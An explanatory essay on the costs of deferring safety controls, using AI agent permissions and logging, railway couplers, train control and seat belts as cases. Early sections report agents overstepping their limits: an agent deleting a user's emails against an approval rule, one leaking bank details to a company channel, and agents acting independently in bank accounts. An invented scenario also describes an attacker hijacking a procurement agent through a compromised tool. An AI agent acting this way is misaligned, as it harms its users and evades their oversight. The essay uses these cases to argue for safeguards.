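# Why safety controls put off until evidence arrives are often hard to add later

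## What it means to put off a safety control

A safety control, or safeguard, is a device, rule or procedure that prevents or limits harm from a system. Companies and governments often put one off until they have evidence they need it. By then the system may be in wide use, and adding the control can cost much more than building it in from the start, though sometimes it costs less.

Suppose a company is about to connect an AI agent to its email and payment system. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction. The company's agent will read invoices from suppliers, answer suppliers' questions and pay them. Before switching it on, the company could build per-action permissions, which means that software outside the model checks each email and payment against what the task requires. It could also build a full log of what the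 agent read, what it did and who asked for it. Both take engineers' time, and the agent works without them, so the company could launch now and add them if something goes wrong.

Coarser permissions than these are enough for most software. But Wei and Xiong point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) that a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. An ordinary accounting program sends the messages its programmers wrote it to send, but an agent works out its own requests as it runs, so whoever grants the permission can't list beforehand what it will cover.

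The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber security agencies co-wrote, gives an invented example of launching first and leaving controls for later. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, rewrites contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because they record the attacker's actions as those of a trusted agent.

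Fixing this takes more work than the step the organisation skipped would have taken. A retrofit is the addition of a control to systems already built and in use, and a wait-and-see policy is a decision to hold off until harm or a dangerous ability appears. Retrofits are usually hard because of the installed base, meaning all the units, users and connected systems that exist when someone proposes the control. In the procurement example, the installed base includes the other agents, which now depend on the first agent having wide access.

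Early choices also affect how difficult or likely later ones are, which is called path dependence. Suppose the company let all its agents share one login because that was quicker to set up. A year later, giving each agent its own login means reissuing credentials for every connected system. If the company keeps the shared login because switching would hold up payments for weeks, even though everyone there agrees separate logins are better, it is in lock-in, the strong form of path dependence. Network effects add to lock-in because a product or standard becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, so nobody wants to be the first to leave.

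Rule-makers can make a retrofit easier by grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from a new rule. The company might require per-action permissions for every agent it launches from January and exempt the older ones. This avoids most of the difficulty, but the existing agents remain as risky as before. A gatekeeper can sometimes avoid this trade-off. A gatekeeper is one of a few parties through which all activity must pass, such as the processor that handles all the company's payments, so a check there covers every agent, old or new.

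The company could also set a trigger, which is a result or event, named in advance, that obliges an organisation to add a control. For example, it could say, "We will build permissions after the first payment to a wrong account." Saying "We will look at it if problems come up" would not set a trigger, because it commits nobody to anything.

### The main safeguards for an agent

Permissions and logs are two of the six safeguards that come up most often for agents:

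- An identity of its own lets other systems distinguish the agent from its user and from other agents.
- Permissions set what the agent may do, by tool, by task or by single action.
- Isolation limits what the agent can reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.
- Logs record what the agent did, so that people can reconstruct it afterwards.
- Monitoring checks the agent's behaviour while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.
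- A way to stop the agent lets a person halt it partway through a task.

These are ordinary controls, but adoption has been uneven. Chan and colleagues, for example, have proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs so that users and regulators can see what agents do, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News, October 2026) describes major US banks finding agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts. In many cases the customer had handed over a username and password. The bank then has to infer from behaviour whether it is dealing with the customer or the software. The difference matters because sources at several banks described agents acting independently of their users' instructions, as Bonk reported in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (2026).

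Isolation differs from permissions because it still holds when an agent oversteps its permissions or when someone has set them too broadly. Even AI laboratories apply isolation unevenly. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

### The case for waiting

A company that launches first and fixes later isn't necessarily careless. In *Searching for Safety*, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks and learning from the errors usually makes people safer than trying to prevent every harm in advance. He reasoned partly that wealth protects people by buying better food and more visits to the doctor, so an expensive safety rule can kill more people than it saves. This summary of his argument comes from *Risks in the Modern World*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a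 US group that campaigns against regulation.

The company's budget has the same kind of limit. An engineer who is building logs can't use that time to build something else that might guard against a more likely harm. Full logs are also expensive. The six agencies recommend them, but warn that agents generate very large and repetitive records that are hard to extract anything useful from.

Many feared harms never happen, but this supports waiting less than it may seem to. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes two examples. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that organisms altered with recombinant DNA might spread catastrophically if they escaped the laboratory. Later, a few physicists thought it worth checking whether new particle colliders could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. The research went ahead in both cases and neither disaster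 happened, though the article leaves open the possibility that everyone was lucky. Two cases also can't establish that most fears are unfounded, and the biologists did more than wait. They paused their work and restarted it under tighter laboratory rules.

There is better evidence for the worry that early rules will hit the wrong target. According to the same article, legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research worded the bans so clumsily that researchers easily got around them. A ban can also push people towards something worse. Wildavsky's example, on the website Contemporary Thinkers, is a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If regulators ban it, manufacturers may switch to a substitute they know much less about.

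The same could easily happen with agents. Wei and Xiong complain that the industry is standardising the connections between agents and tools before it has agreed on what an agent's authority consists of. They think permissions should limit effects, such as how much money an agent spends or what data it discloses and to whom. If they are right, a company that spends this year writing permissions tool by tool will have to redo much of that work.

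Later tools may also make controls easier to add. *AgentBound* (2025) is an access-control system for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard released in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It automatically generates access policies for existing tool servers with high accuracy and negligible slowdown. Anyone who had written those policies by hand a few months earlier would have done work that software could now do. Identity controls also seem to be getting easier to add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes identity as moving out of individual applications and into infrastructure that cloud platforms share.

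This is a good argument. Economists have had a formal version of it since 1974, and it is also used in the current dispute over how much evidence AI rules should require. But it depends on people noticing and surviving the errors, and Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. It also depends on the repair remaining practical during the wait, which, according to an older argument, it often doesn't.

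### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, people can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, treat this as his best-known idea and the one read most superficially.

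Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 a manufacturer or a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but changing cars had become very hard. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them too. He called the result entrenchment, which Genus and Stirling liken to lock-in. Change is also politically difficult because a widely used technology has owners, workers and customers who want to keep it as it is.

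Control is clearly possible, so the dilemma can't be literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds a lot of success. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Regulators began cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but the controls did catch up. The article calls this a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

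That distinction helps with the company's decision. A payment to the wrong account and a confidential email to the wrong person are old harms, even if their cause is new. The company can't reasonably claim ignorance of them. Ignorance is a better excuse for harms that come from many agents interacting, because the mechanism itself may be unfamiliar.

Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that people can correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called a decision "corrigible" if a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage in the meantime, and takes little time and money to undo. He also advised keeping several options open, preferring systems whose performance doesn't suffer much from error, and keeping down the "control cost", which is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. If that cost is unknown, he advised choosing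 the option with low fixed costs, so that there is less to write off. For the same reason, he preferred many small units to a few huge ones, and accepted that this gives up economies of scale.

For the company, this might mean starting the agent on small payments to a few suppliers, with a person able to reverse each payment. The six agencies take a similar position, advising organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

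Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could estimate the cost of a system for monitoring it either. If the mistakes that corrigibility guards against turn out to be trivial or rare, the money is wasted. And when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible path. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone, without predicting what will happen to it. That seems right, but knowing how flexible a system is isn't enough to decide whether the flexibility is worth the money.

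Croy's own view is more moderate. Croy holds that some developments are easier to predict than others, and that developers should keep at least some corrigible options among those they pursue. People in 1990, for example, could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the petrol car. The objection applies most strongly to maximizing flexibility, and much less to an easy precaution such as a spending cap on the agent.

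### Four questions

Whether a delay was a mistake depends on several things that are easy to run together. For any control that someone put off, it helps to ask separately:

1. Did the evidence arrive?
2. Did anyone act on it?
3. What did the retrofit cost?
4. Did it work?

Someone has to be able to collect evidence, and a company that puts off keeping logs may also be putting off the evidence that would show it needs them. If it does keep good records and the harm never shows up, waiting was probably the right decision.

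Governments can also take a long time to act on evidence after it arrives. They took up the depletion of the ozone layer soon after chemists described the mechanism in the 1970s. But climate change reached the policy agenda two to three decades after scientists had confirmed that the effect could be large, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. More research would not have prevented that delay.

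One way to express the cost of delay is the retrofit cost ratio, which is the cost of adding a control later divided by the cost of building it in at the start. If per-action permissions would have cost the company $20,000 at launch and cost $100,000 two years later, the ratio is five. The ratio can fall below one when better tools make the control cheaper to add. It doesn't include the harm done during the delay, and it can miss what people give up to make the repair.

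Shane Mac, who runs a software company, had an agent that reported on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to a company channel called "Exec-team", as Heaton recounts in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (2026). All his agents shared the same connections, including the one to his company's Slack. Mac fixed this by disconnecting everything, including Google, calendars, banking and payments. That probably took minutes, but it also left the agents unable to do most of what he used them for. A company whose suppliers depend on its agent could not disconnect it so easily.

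A control can also be in place and fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to seek approval before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and shut it down. By her account, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost the instruction during compaction, a step that condenses earlier text to make room for more. The approval rule was only a sentence in the agent's working text, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

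## Railways: couplers from 1869, automatic train control from 1906

American railways have twice fitted a safety device to a network that was already running. One was a coupler that joins two cars without a worker's hands between them, and the other was equipment that brakes a train when the driver fails to. Both retrofits came decades after the devices first worked. The delay was worse for couplers, which prevented thousands of injuries a year for a fairly modest sum. Train control has cost far more than its safety benefits seem to be worth.

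### The link and pin

In the 1860s an American freight car had a bar at each end with a socket in it. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them and guided an iron loop into the socket as they rolled together. He had to pull his hand away before the cars met and drop a pin through the loop with the other. Americans called this coupler the "man killer", according to the International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, which compared accident figures from 15 countries in the 1920s. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, describes people judging a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

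Brakemen also worked the brakes by hand, climbing onto the roofs of moving cars to turn a handwheel on each one. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. In the automatic version, compressed air holds the brakes off, so if the train comes apart, the pressure falls and the brakes come on by themselves. By 1880 American railways had it on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*.

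Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, patented a safer coupler in 1873. It closes by itself when two cars meet, and a coupled pair looks like two hands with hooked fingers. The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars over the next four years. The railway's 5,000 freight cars kept the link and pin, as did the 13,697 freight cars of its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad. This account comes from Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

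Railways treated passenger and freight cars differently because of interchange, the practice of passing freight cars from one company to the next so that nobody had to unload and reload the goods. Passenger cars rarely left their own railway, but any freight car might end up beside any other. A railway that put Janney couplers on its freight cars would have paid for equipment that didn't match its neighbours'. Air brakes had a similar network effect. The air reaches each car through the one ahead, so a single car without a pipe cuts off every car behind it.

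Inventors had also produced too many choices, with more than 900 coupler patents by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887. The Master Car Builders Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars, put off choosing among them at meeting after meeting. It began testing designs in 1885 and made the Janney type its standard in 1887. A year later the company that controlled Janney's patent gave up part of its rights so that other manufacturers could make matching couplers. Webb's *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes* explains that the standard fixed only the coupler's outline, and makers could still compete on the mechanism.

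By 1888 the railways had a working coupler design, a common standard and free use of the part that had to match, but fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. The standard was voluntary, and each railway seems to have been waiting for the others to go first.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had watched a brakeman crush his hand between two cars, did the most to change this. He wrote articles, won a seat on Iowa's railway commission and then lobbied Congress. Opponents kept telling him that his proposals would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt the industry. That is about $25 to $30 per freight car. Some railways came to support a federal law anyway, because the states had begun passing conflicting safety laws.

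Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. From January 1898, no railway could use a car in interstate traffic unless it coupled automatically and workers could uncouple it without going between the cars. Each train also needed enough power-braked cars for the driver to control it without brakemen on the roofs. The fine was $100 per violation. A clause on injured workers' claims may have mattered more. Until then, a court could decide that an injured worker had accepted the danger by staying in the job, but the Act ended that defence where the equipment was unlawful.

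The railways had almost five years to comply, and they missed the deadline. About two thirds of their cars had the couplers by mid-1898. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, used its power under the Act to extend the deadline to August 1900. The table gives the International Labour Office's figures for vehicles, including locomotives, and for employees killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling.

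| Year to June | Vehicles with automatic couplers | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 25% | 433 | 11,277 |
| 1894 | 27% | 251 | 7,240 |
| 1895 | 31% | 291 | 8,137 |
| 1896 | 41% | 229 | 8,457 |
| 1897 | 51% | 214 | 6,283 |
| 1898 | 67% | 209 | 5,433 |
| 1899 | 81% | 196 | 5,281 |
| 1900 | 94% | 228 | 3,970 |
| 1901 | 97% | 198 | 2,768 |
| 1902 | 98% | 143 | 2,113 |

Couplers can't explain all of this. The largest fall in deaths came between 1893 and 1894, when the share of vehicles with automatic couplers hardly changed. A financial panic had cut traffic, and railways employed about a tenth fewer trainmen. A fairer comparison starts in 1894. Over the next eight years, injuries fell by 71% while the number of trainmen grew by 40%.

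Between 1893 and 1907 the injury rate from all causes rose from 36 to 52 per thousand railway employees, while the rate from coupling fell from 12.9 to 2.4. It's hard to see what besides automatic couplers could have made coupling so much safer while railway work in general became more dangerous. The effect on deaths was smaller. Coupling killed 299 people in 1907, when the railways had many more workers and much more traffic. McDonald's figures for trainmen alone don't always agree with the table but also show a decline. Deaths fell from 1.7 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 0.7 in 1908, and injuries fell from 49 to 11.

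During the phase-in, in the seven years to June 1900, coupling killed 1,618 workers and injured 44,801. If those years had been as safe as the average of 1901 and 1902, about 420 fewer workers would have died and about 28,000 fewer would have been injured. Some of this harm was unavoidable, because nobody could refit 1.3 million vehicles at once. But the estimate leaves out the twenty years between Janney's patent and the law, including the six years after the industry had agreed on a standard.

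The cost looks reasonable by comparison. By 1902 coupling was injuring about 5,000 fewer people a year than in 1894. Even if the opponents' highest estimate of $30 million was right, the cost was about $600 per injury avoided over ten years, without counting the deaths avoided or the benefits of better brakes. The evidence was available long before 1893, and waiting for more gained very little.

Brakes were phased in more gradually. A second Act in 1903 required power brakes on half the cars in each train and let the regulator raise the minimum, which it did to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. The Act also closed a loophole for railways that ran within one state but exchanged cars with railways that crossed state lines. Webb puts the share of cars and locomotives with train brakes at under 12% in 1889 and over 98% in 1910. A rising minimum was practical for brakes because a train could carry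 its unbraked cars at the back, but it would not have worked for couplers because each one has to match the coupler it connects to.

### Why Europe still couples wagons by hand

European railways kept the screw coupler. A worker stands between the buffers of two wagons and joins them by hand, which takes two to five minutes per wagon, according to Railway News' *DAC4EU Consortium Completes EUR 30M DAC Project in Germany*. After the American law, railways in France, Britain, Germany and several other countries experimented with automatic couplers, with little result.

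Britain had a decent reason to wait before adopting automatic couplers. Its shunters, the workers who sort and join wagons, used a long pole to couple goods wagons without stepping between them. Just before the First World War, coupling killed about 2 in every 100,000 British railway employees a year. The American rate was 14 in 100,000, even after automatic couplers had arrived. In a 1908 report for a government committee, Colonel Yorke asked whether so few accidents could justify the cost, and how the railways would handle the danger to men and trains during the changeover.

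Fatal accident rates on the Continent were mostly around 0.11 or 0.12 per thousand, close to the American rate and several times the British one. The International Labour Office estimated that coupling killed about 225 people a year in eleven European countries. It warned that countries counted accidents differently, and that rates for all employees made coupling look safer than it was. Even with Britain's good record, shunting there was very dangerous. Railway work of all kinds killed 2.35 per thousand British shunters a year, compared with 0.93 per thousand miners.

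By the early 1920s, all of India's metre-gauge and narrower railways used automatic couplers, on about 65,000 coaches and wagons. About 145,000 other Indian vehicles still didn't have them. The narrow lines could change without waiting for the rest because their wagons can't run on wider track. European wagons cross borders and mix freely, so far fewer groups of them can change on their own, which may be what held Europe back.

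Europe is now trying again with Digital Automatic Coupling (DAC). It joins wagons automatically and carries power and data along the train, so equipment on the wagons can automate jobs such as brake tests. *Summary on draft DAC deployment funding/financing mechanisms* (de la Haye, 2024) estimates that refitting a fleet of about 450,000 wagons and 17,000 locomotives between 2028 and 2032 would cost about €13 billion at 2021 prices. Inflation would add about €2 billion, bringing the total to roughly €33,000 per wagon with the locomotives included. This excludes staff training, extra shunting and the time vehicles spend out of service.

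Agreeing on who should pay is harder than the engineering. Most of the cost falls on wagons, and many wagons belong to keepers, companies that own them but may not run trains. The companies that run trains would probably get much of the saving in shunting time. De la Haye finds no business case for the industry even over ten years. Over 30 years, society would gain between €1.50 and €2.00 for each euro spent, but that includes the benefits of lower emissions and of freight moving from road to rail. Much of the benefit therefore goes to people outside the industry, and the industry wants governments to pay a large share.

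A locomotive with a hybrid coupler can pull wagons of either kind, so operators wouldn't need two sets of locomotives during the changeover. But installing one can be difficult, especially on old shunting locomotives that can't take the weight or lack a suitable frame. A hybrid locomotive also doesn't make it possible to couple an old wagon to a new one, so the plan is to convert freely mixing wagons in one short period, which the industry calls a "big bang".

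The digital automatic coupling (DAC) project is still at the testing stage in 2026. DAC4EU, a €30 million German-funded trial, ran from 2020 to June 2026. Germany has since offered almost €36 million for further trials, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026). Bahnblogstelle's *Bundesregierung sieht Potenzial durch DAK* (2026) reports that the government expects DAC to save money but hasn't said how much. Switzerland has committed €193 million to its own rollout, according to the railway news site RAILTARGET.

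RAILTARGET reports that the first large commercial tests should start in 2027, in a 36-month project that the EU is helping to fund. The 2024 plan had trial trains entering service from the end of 2026 and mass conversion beginning in 2028, so the schedule already looks tight. Europe has only about a third as many wagons to refit as the United States had vehicles in 1893, but it has no date that binds everyone at once, and de la Haye assumes that the market won't produce one without help from governments.

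### Train control from 1906 to Chatsworth

While couplers protect workers beside the train, automatic train control protects everyone on board if the driver misses a signal. In early versions, equipment along the track applied the brakes if the driver didn't respond to a warning. In 1906 Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to investigate such devices, and in 1920 it gave the Commission the power to require them. Two years later the Commission ordered 49 railways to install them on about 5,000 miles of track. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 briefing for Congress, sets out this history.

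In 1947 the Commission issued a broader order requiring any railway that ran trains at 80 miles per hour or more to install automatic brakes or cab signals, which repeat the trackside signals inside the driver's cab. The Commission expected the order to add equipment to about 27,000 miles of track, but a railway could avoid the expense by limiting its trains to 79 miles per hour. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which took over railway safety from the Commission, reviewed the threshold in 1983 and saw no compelling reason to change it.

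In 1969 two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The next year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) study automatic control at places where passenger trains meet other trains. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the FRA was free to decline. The NTSB put train control on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. After a 1996 collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people, the NTSB asked the FRA to require the technology wherever commuter and intercity passenger trains run.

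The FRA gave its reasons for refusing in 1998. The equipment was expensive, and freight railways own much of the track that passenger trains use, so passenger companies couldn't make those lines much safer unless the freight companies invested too. Couplers had posed the same problem, except that their benefit depended on the equipment on neighbouring cars rather than on locomotives and track. The FRA also worried that higher costs would force passenger railways to cut services and push travellers onto less safe transport, which is similar to Wildavsky's argument about safety rules that cause more deaths than they prevent.

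In 2004 the FRA sent Congress a cost-benefit analysis, which found that positive train control (PTC), the modern version of the technology, would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth. In its letter, the FRA added that "we believe PTC will be more affordable in the future". That statement didn't commit anyone to a date or a price, so it wasn't a trigger.

Two accidents then led Congress to require positive train control (PTC). In 2005 a switch left in the wrong position sent a train carrying chlorine onto a side track, where it hit a parked train. The gas killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. Members of Congress began drafting the law. Then, on 12 September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train head-on at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Investigators believed the commuter train's driver had missed a red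 signal while texting. President Bush signed the law on 16 October, 34 days after the crash.

The evidence hadn't changed much in those 34 days, because the FRA already knew that drivers miss signals and that PTC would stop the train. Similar accidents had happened for 39 years before a single terrible one led Congress to act.

### Why the installation took twelve years

The 2008 law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC). A PTC system has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Equipment along the track sends signals and speed limits to a computer on the locomotive. If the driver doesn't slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes.

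By early 2013, an FRA official could name only four railways that were perhaps on schedule. In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for any railway that had installed its hardware, acquired its radio frequencies and met certain other conditions. The railways met the last deadline, 31 December 2020, according to NTSB (2021).

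Interoperability caused much of the delay. Locomotives often run on another company's track, and their computers have to process the signals there without a break at the boundary. Before 2008, several railways had been developing their own systems with little attention to whether those systems would work together. The law didn't choose a technical standard, and railways installed three main systems. Congress had an easier task in 1893 because the Master Car Builders had agreed on a coupler six years earlier.

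PTC also depends on radio, so each railway needed the right to use suitable frequencies along its routes. These were especially hard to find in cities, where demand is high. If railways share frequencies and a few large ones own the licences, those few can set the price that a smaller or newer railway must pay to run trains at all.

Testing then took longer than many railways expected. Reyes (2018), the FRA's chief counsel, explained the reasons to Congress in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*. All 41 railways covered by the law relied on the same few suppliers. Some commuter lines spent years negotiating contracts because of disputes over insurance and liability. The hardware and software kept failing in ways that took a long time to diagnose. Some railways that ran on other companies' track complained that the owners gave them no chance to test. Almost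 ten years after the law passed, railways had only recently begun to check that their systems worked together.

Skipping the tests would have been unwise. After a train collision killed 40 people in China in 2011, investigators found that the train control system hadn't been tested enough. In Japan, an audit after a deadly derailment in 2005 found that on many curves the speed that triggered the brakes was too high to prevent derailments. In Spain, 79 people died in 2013 when a train took a curve too fast. Staff had switched off part of the train's control system because it wasn't working properly.

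The delay also led to deaths. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve too fast near DuPont, Washington, and three passengers died. Engineers were still installing PTC on the line, and the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* states that a working system would have stopped the train before the curve. Grandfathering made the crash worse. The cars didn't meet a 1999 rule on crash protection, but the FRA had let Amtrak keep using them because they predated it. The NTSB found that the failure of the cars led directly to the three deaths.

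Less than two months later, the retrofit helped create a hazard. At Cayce, South Carolina, the freight railway CSX had suspended its signals for work that included preparing for PTC, so dispatchers were directing trains by giving permissions. A switch was still set for a side track, and an Amtrak train was diverted onto that track and hit a parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. Yorke had worried about the same kind of danger in 1908, when he asked how British railways would get through a change of couplers.

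### Was the delay a mistake?

The NTSB counts almost 300 deaths in the 50 years after Darien, or about six a year, in more than 150 accidents that PTC could have prevented. To compare lives with money, regulators use the value of a statistical life, the amount they consider worth spending to prevent one expected death. US transport officials were using roughly $10 million in the late 2010s. At that value, preventing all 300 deaths was worth about $3 billion, or $60 million a year.

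Installation cost about $14 billion, almost five times the value of every death in those 50 years. Upkeep is the larger expense. Reyes put operations and maintenance at 15% to 20% of the capital cost each year, or $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion. An earlier FRA forecast was $850 million a year, which is still 14 times the yearly value of the lives. Using the FRA forecast, installing PTC and running it for 50 years would cost $56.5 billion, before discounting future costs. A life would have to be worth nearly $190 million to justify the system on deaths alone.

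The FRA estimated PTC's safety benefits at $90 million a year, counting injuries, damaged equipment, evacuations, chemical clean-up and delayed freight as well as deaths. That is still far below the system's cost. Judged on safety benefits alone, the 2004 finding appears to have been right, and postponing PTC saved a great deal of money.

The best objection is that past accidents may be a poor guide to the worst one. The chlorine crash killed nine people, and a similar leak in a crowded city could kill many more. That risk matters, but to cover even the lower estimate of upkeep, PTC would have to prevent an additional disaster every decade that would kill about 760 people. That seems too many for a rail network where accidents of all kinds killed 75 passengers in the ten years to February 2016.

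In those same ten years, 95% of the 7,695 people killed on the railways were trespassers or died at road crossings, and the law doesn't require PTC to protect either group. Railways might have saved more lives by spending some of the $14 billion on crossings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that crossing sensors linked to PTC could improve safety more than preventing train collisions does. If railways add them later, PTC will look like a better purchase than it does now.

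The sum also leaves out business benefits, which could reverse the result. The FRA projected that, a decade after full installation, better train control could save railways and their customers up to $4 billion a year by fitting more trains onto the same track and using less fuel. That would exceed even the higher estimate of upkeep. But people disagree about the figure, and it assumes an advanced system that tracks every train continuously and sends information both ways. Most American railways chose a simpler system that was added to their existing signals and offers little or no business benefit. They chose it partly because the advanced system cost more, and partly because it would have made the deadlines harder to meet.

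So the long wait followed by a rushed law may have produced a worse outcome than either an earlier start or a longer wait would have. An earlier start could have let railways agree on a standard and build the equipment into new locomotives. The equipment adds about $55,000, or less than 3%, to the cost of a new $2 million locomotive, but that is almost three quarters of the price of the $75,000 used locomotives that some small railways run. The price also didn't fall as hoped, and the FRA's estimate rose from a little over $10 billion in 2009 to about $14 billion by 2018.

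The delay is hardest to defend for the cheaper devices that already existed. The track at Chatsworth had no automatic brakes or cab signals, reportedly in part because the freight locomotives that shared the line would have needed equipment too. In December 2013 a commuter train in the Bronx took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph, and four people died. That line had an automatic system, but the railway had set it up only to keep trains apart, so it did not limit speed when no other train was near. Other commuter railways already had systems that would have slowed the train. After the crash, the FRA ordered the railway to add speed control.

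## Cars: seat belts and airbags, 1955 to 1998

Unlike a railway coupler, a seat belt protects only people who put it on. For about twenty years after the US government required belts in new cars, most Americans did not wear them. Regulators turned to airbags largely because they work without the occupant doing anything. The airbag rule then took 29 years to go from proposal to full effect, and the first airbags in wide use killed well over a hundred children.

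### Belts that few people wore

Nash Motors was the first American carmaker to offer seat belts, about twenty years before the federal government required them, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Ford sold them as an option from 1955. State laws made them standard in front seats from 1964, and a federal rule required them throughout new cars from January 1968.

A lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%, but few people wore one. The figures below come from the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) and, for last year, NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The surveys used different methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

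| Cars or year | What applied | Belt use |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 models | Belts required in new cars | 9–16% (lap belt alone) |
| 1973 models | Buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974 models | Ignition interlock | 59–67% |
| 1984 | First state belt-use law | 14% |
| 1992 | Laws in 42 states | 62% |
| 2002 | Laws in 49 states | 75% |
| 2025 | Laws in 49 states, stricter in many | 91% |

### The ignition interlock

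The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets car safety standards, found that advertising did little to increase belt use. From January 1972 it accepted a buzzer and light that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it. In one six-city study, 28% of drivers of 1973 cars with buzzers wore belts, compared with 23% of drivers of 1972 cars without a reminder.

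In August 1973 NHTSA went further and required an ignition interlock. The engine wouldn't start until the people in the front seats had sat down and then buckled up, in that order, so leaving a belt permanently fastened no longer defeated the system. Belt use in the new cars more than doubled.

NHTSA had hardly tested the interlock on the public. The Transportation Research Board could find only one earlier study that the agency had paid for, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with a buzzer alone. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. That should have worried the agency, since renters have much less reason to tamper with a car than owners do.

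Many owners disconnected the interlock. Others complained to Congress, which reportedly received more letters about it than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974, 14 months after the rule began, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

NHTSA switched to a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, apparently without evidence for that length. In a trial at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The interlock had a small lasting effect. Automotive Fleet reported that in a survey some years later, 29% of people driving 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 21% of those driving 1976 cars.

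Congress probably threw out a useful control, the persistent reminder, along with the unpopular interlock. David Kidd, a researcher at the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found that reminders can be as effective as interlocks, though he had expected interlocks to do better than any reminder, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019). Many people forget their belts, and a persistent reminder works well for them. People who strongly dislike belts find ways around an interlock, for example by sitting on top of the fastened belt. People also accept reminders much more readily. More than 80% of participants favoured better reminders and only 32% favoured an ignition interlock, as reported in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

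Congress had some reason to doubt long buzzers, because those of 1972 had done little to increase seat belt use. But their sensors were crude, and the ban stopped NHTSA from requiring long buzzers with better sensors. In 1999 the agency rejected a petition for longer reminders because it had no power to require them. Ford fitted them voluntarily, starting with some of its model-year 2000 vehicles.

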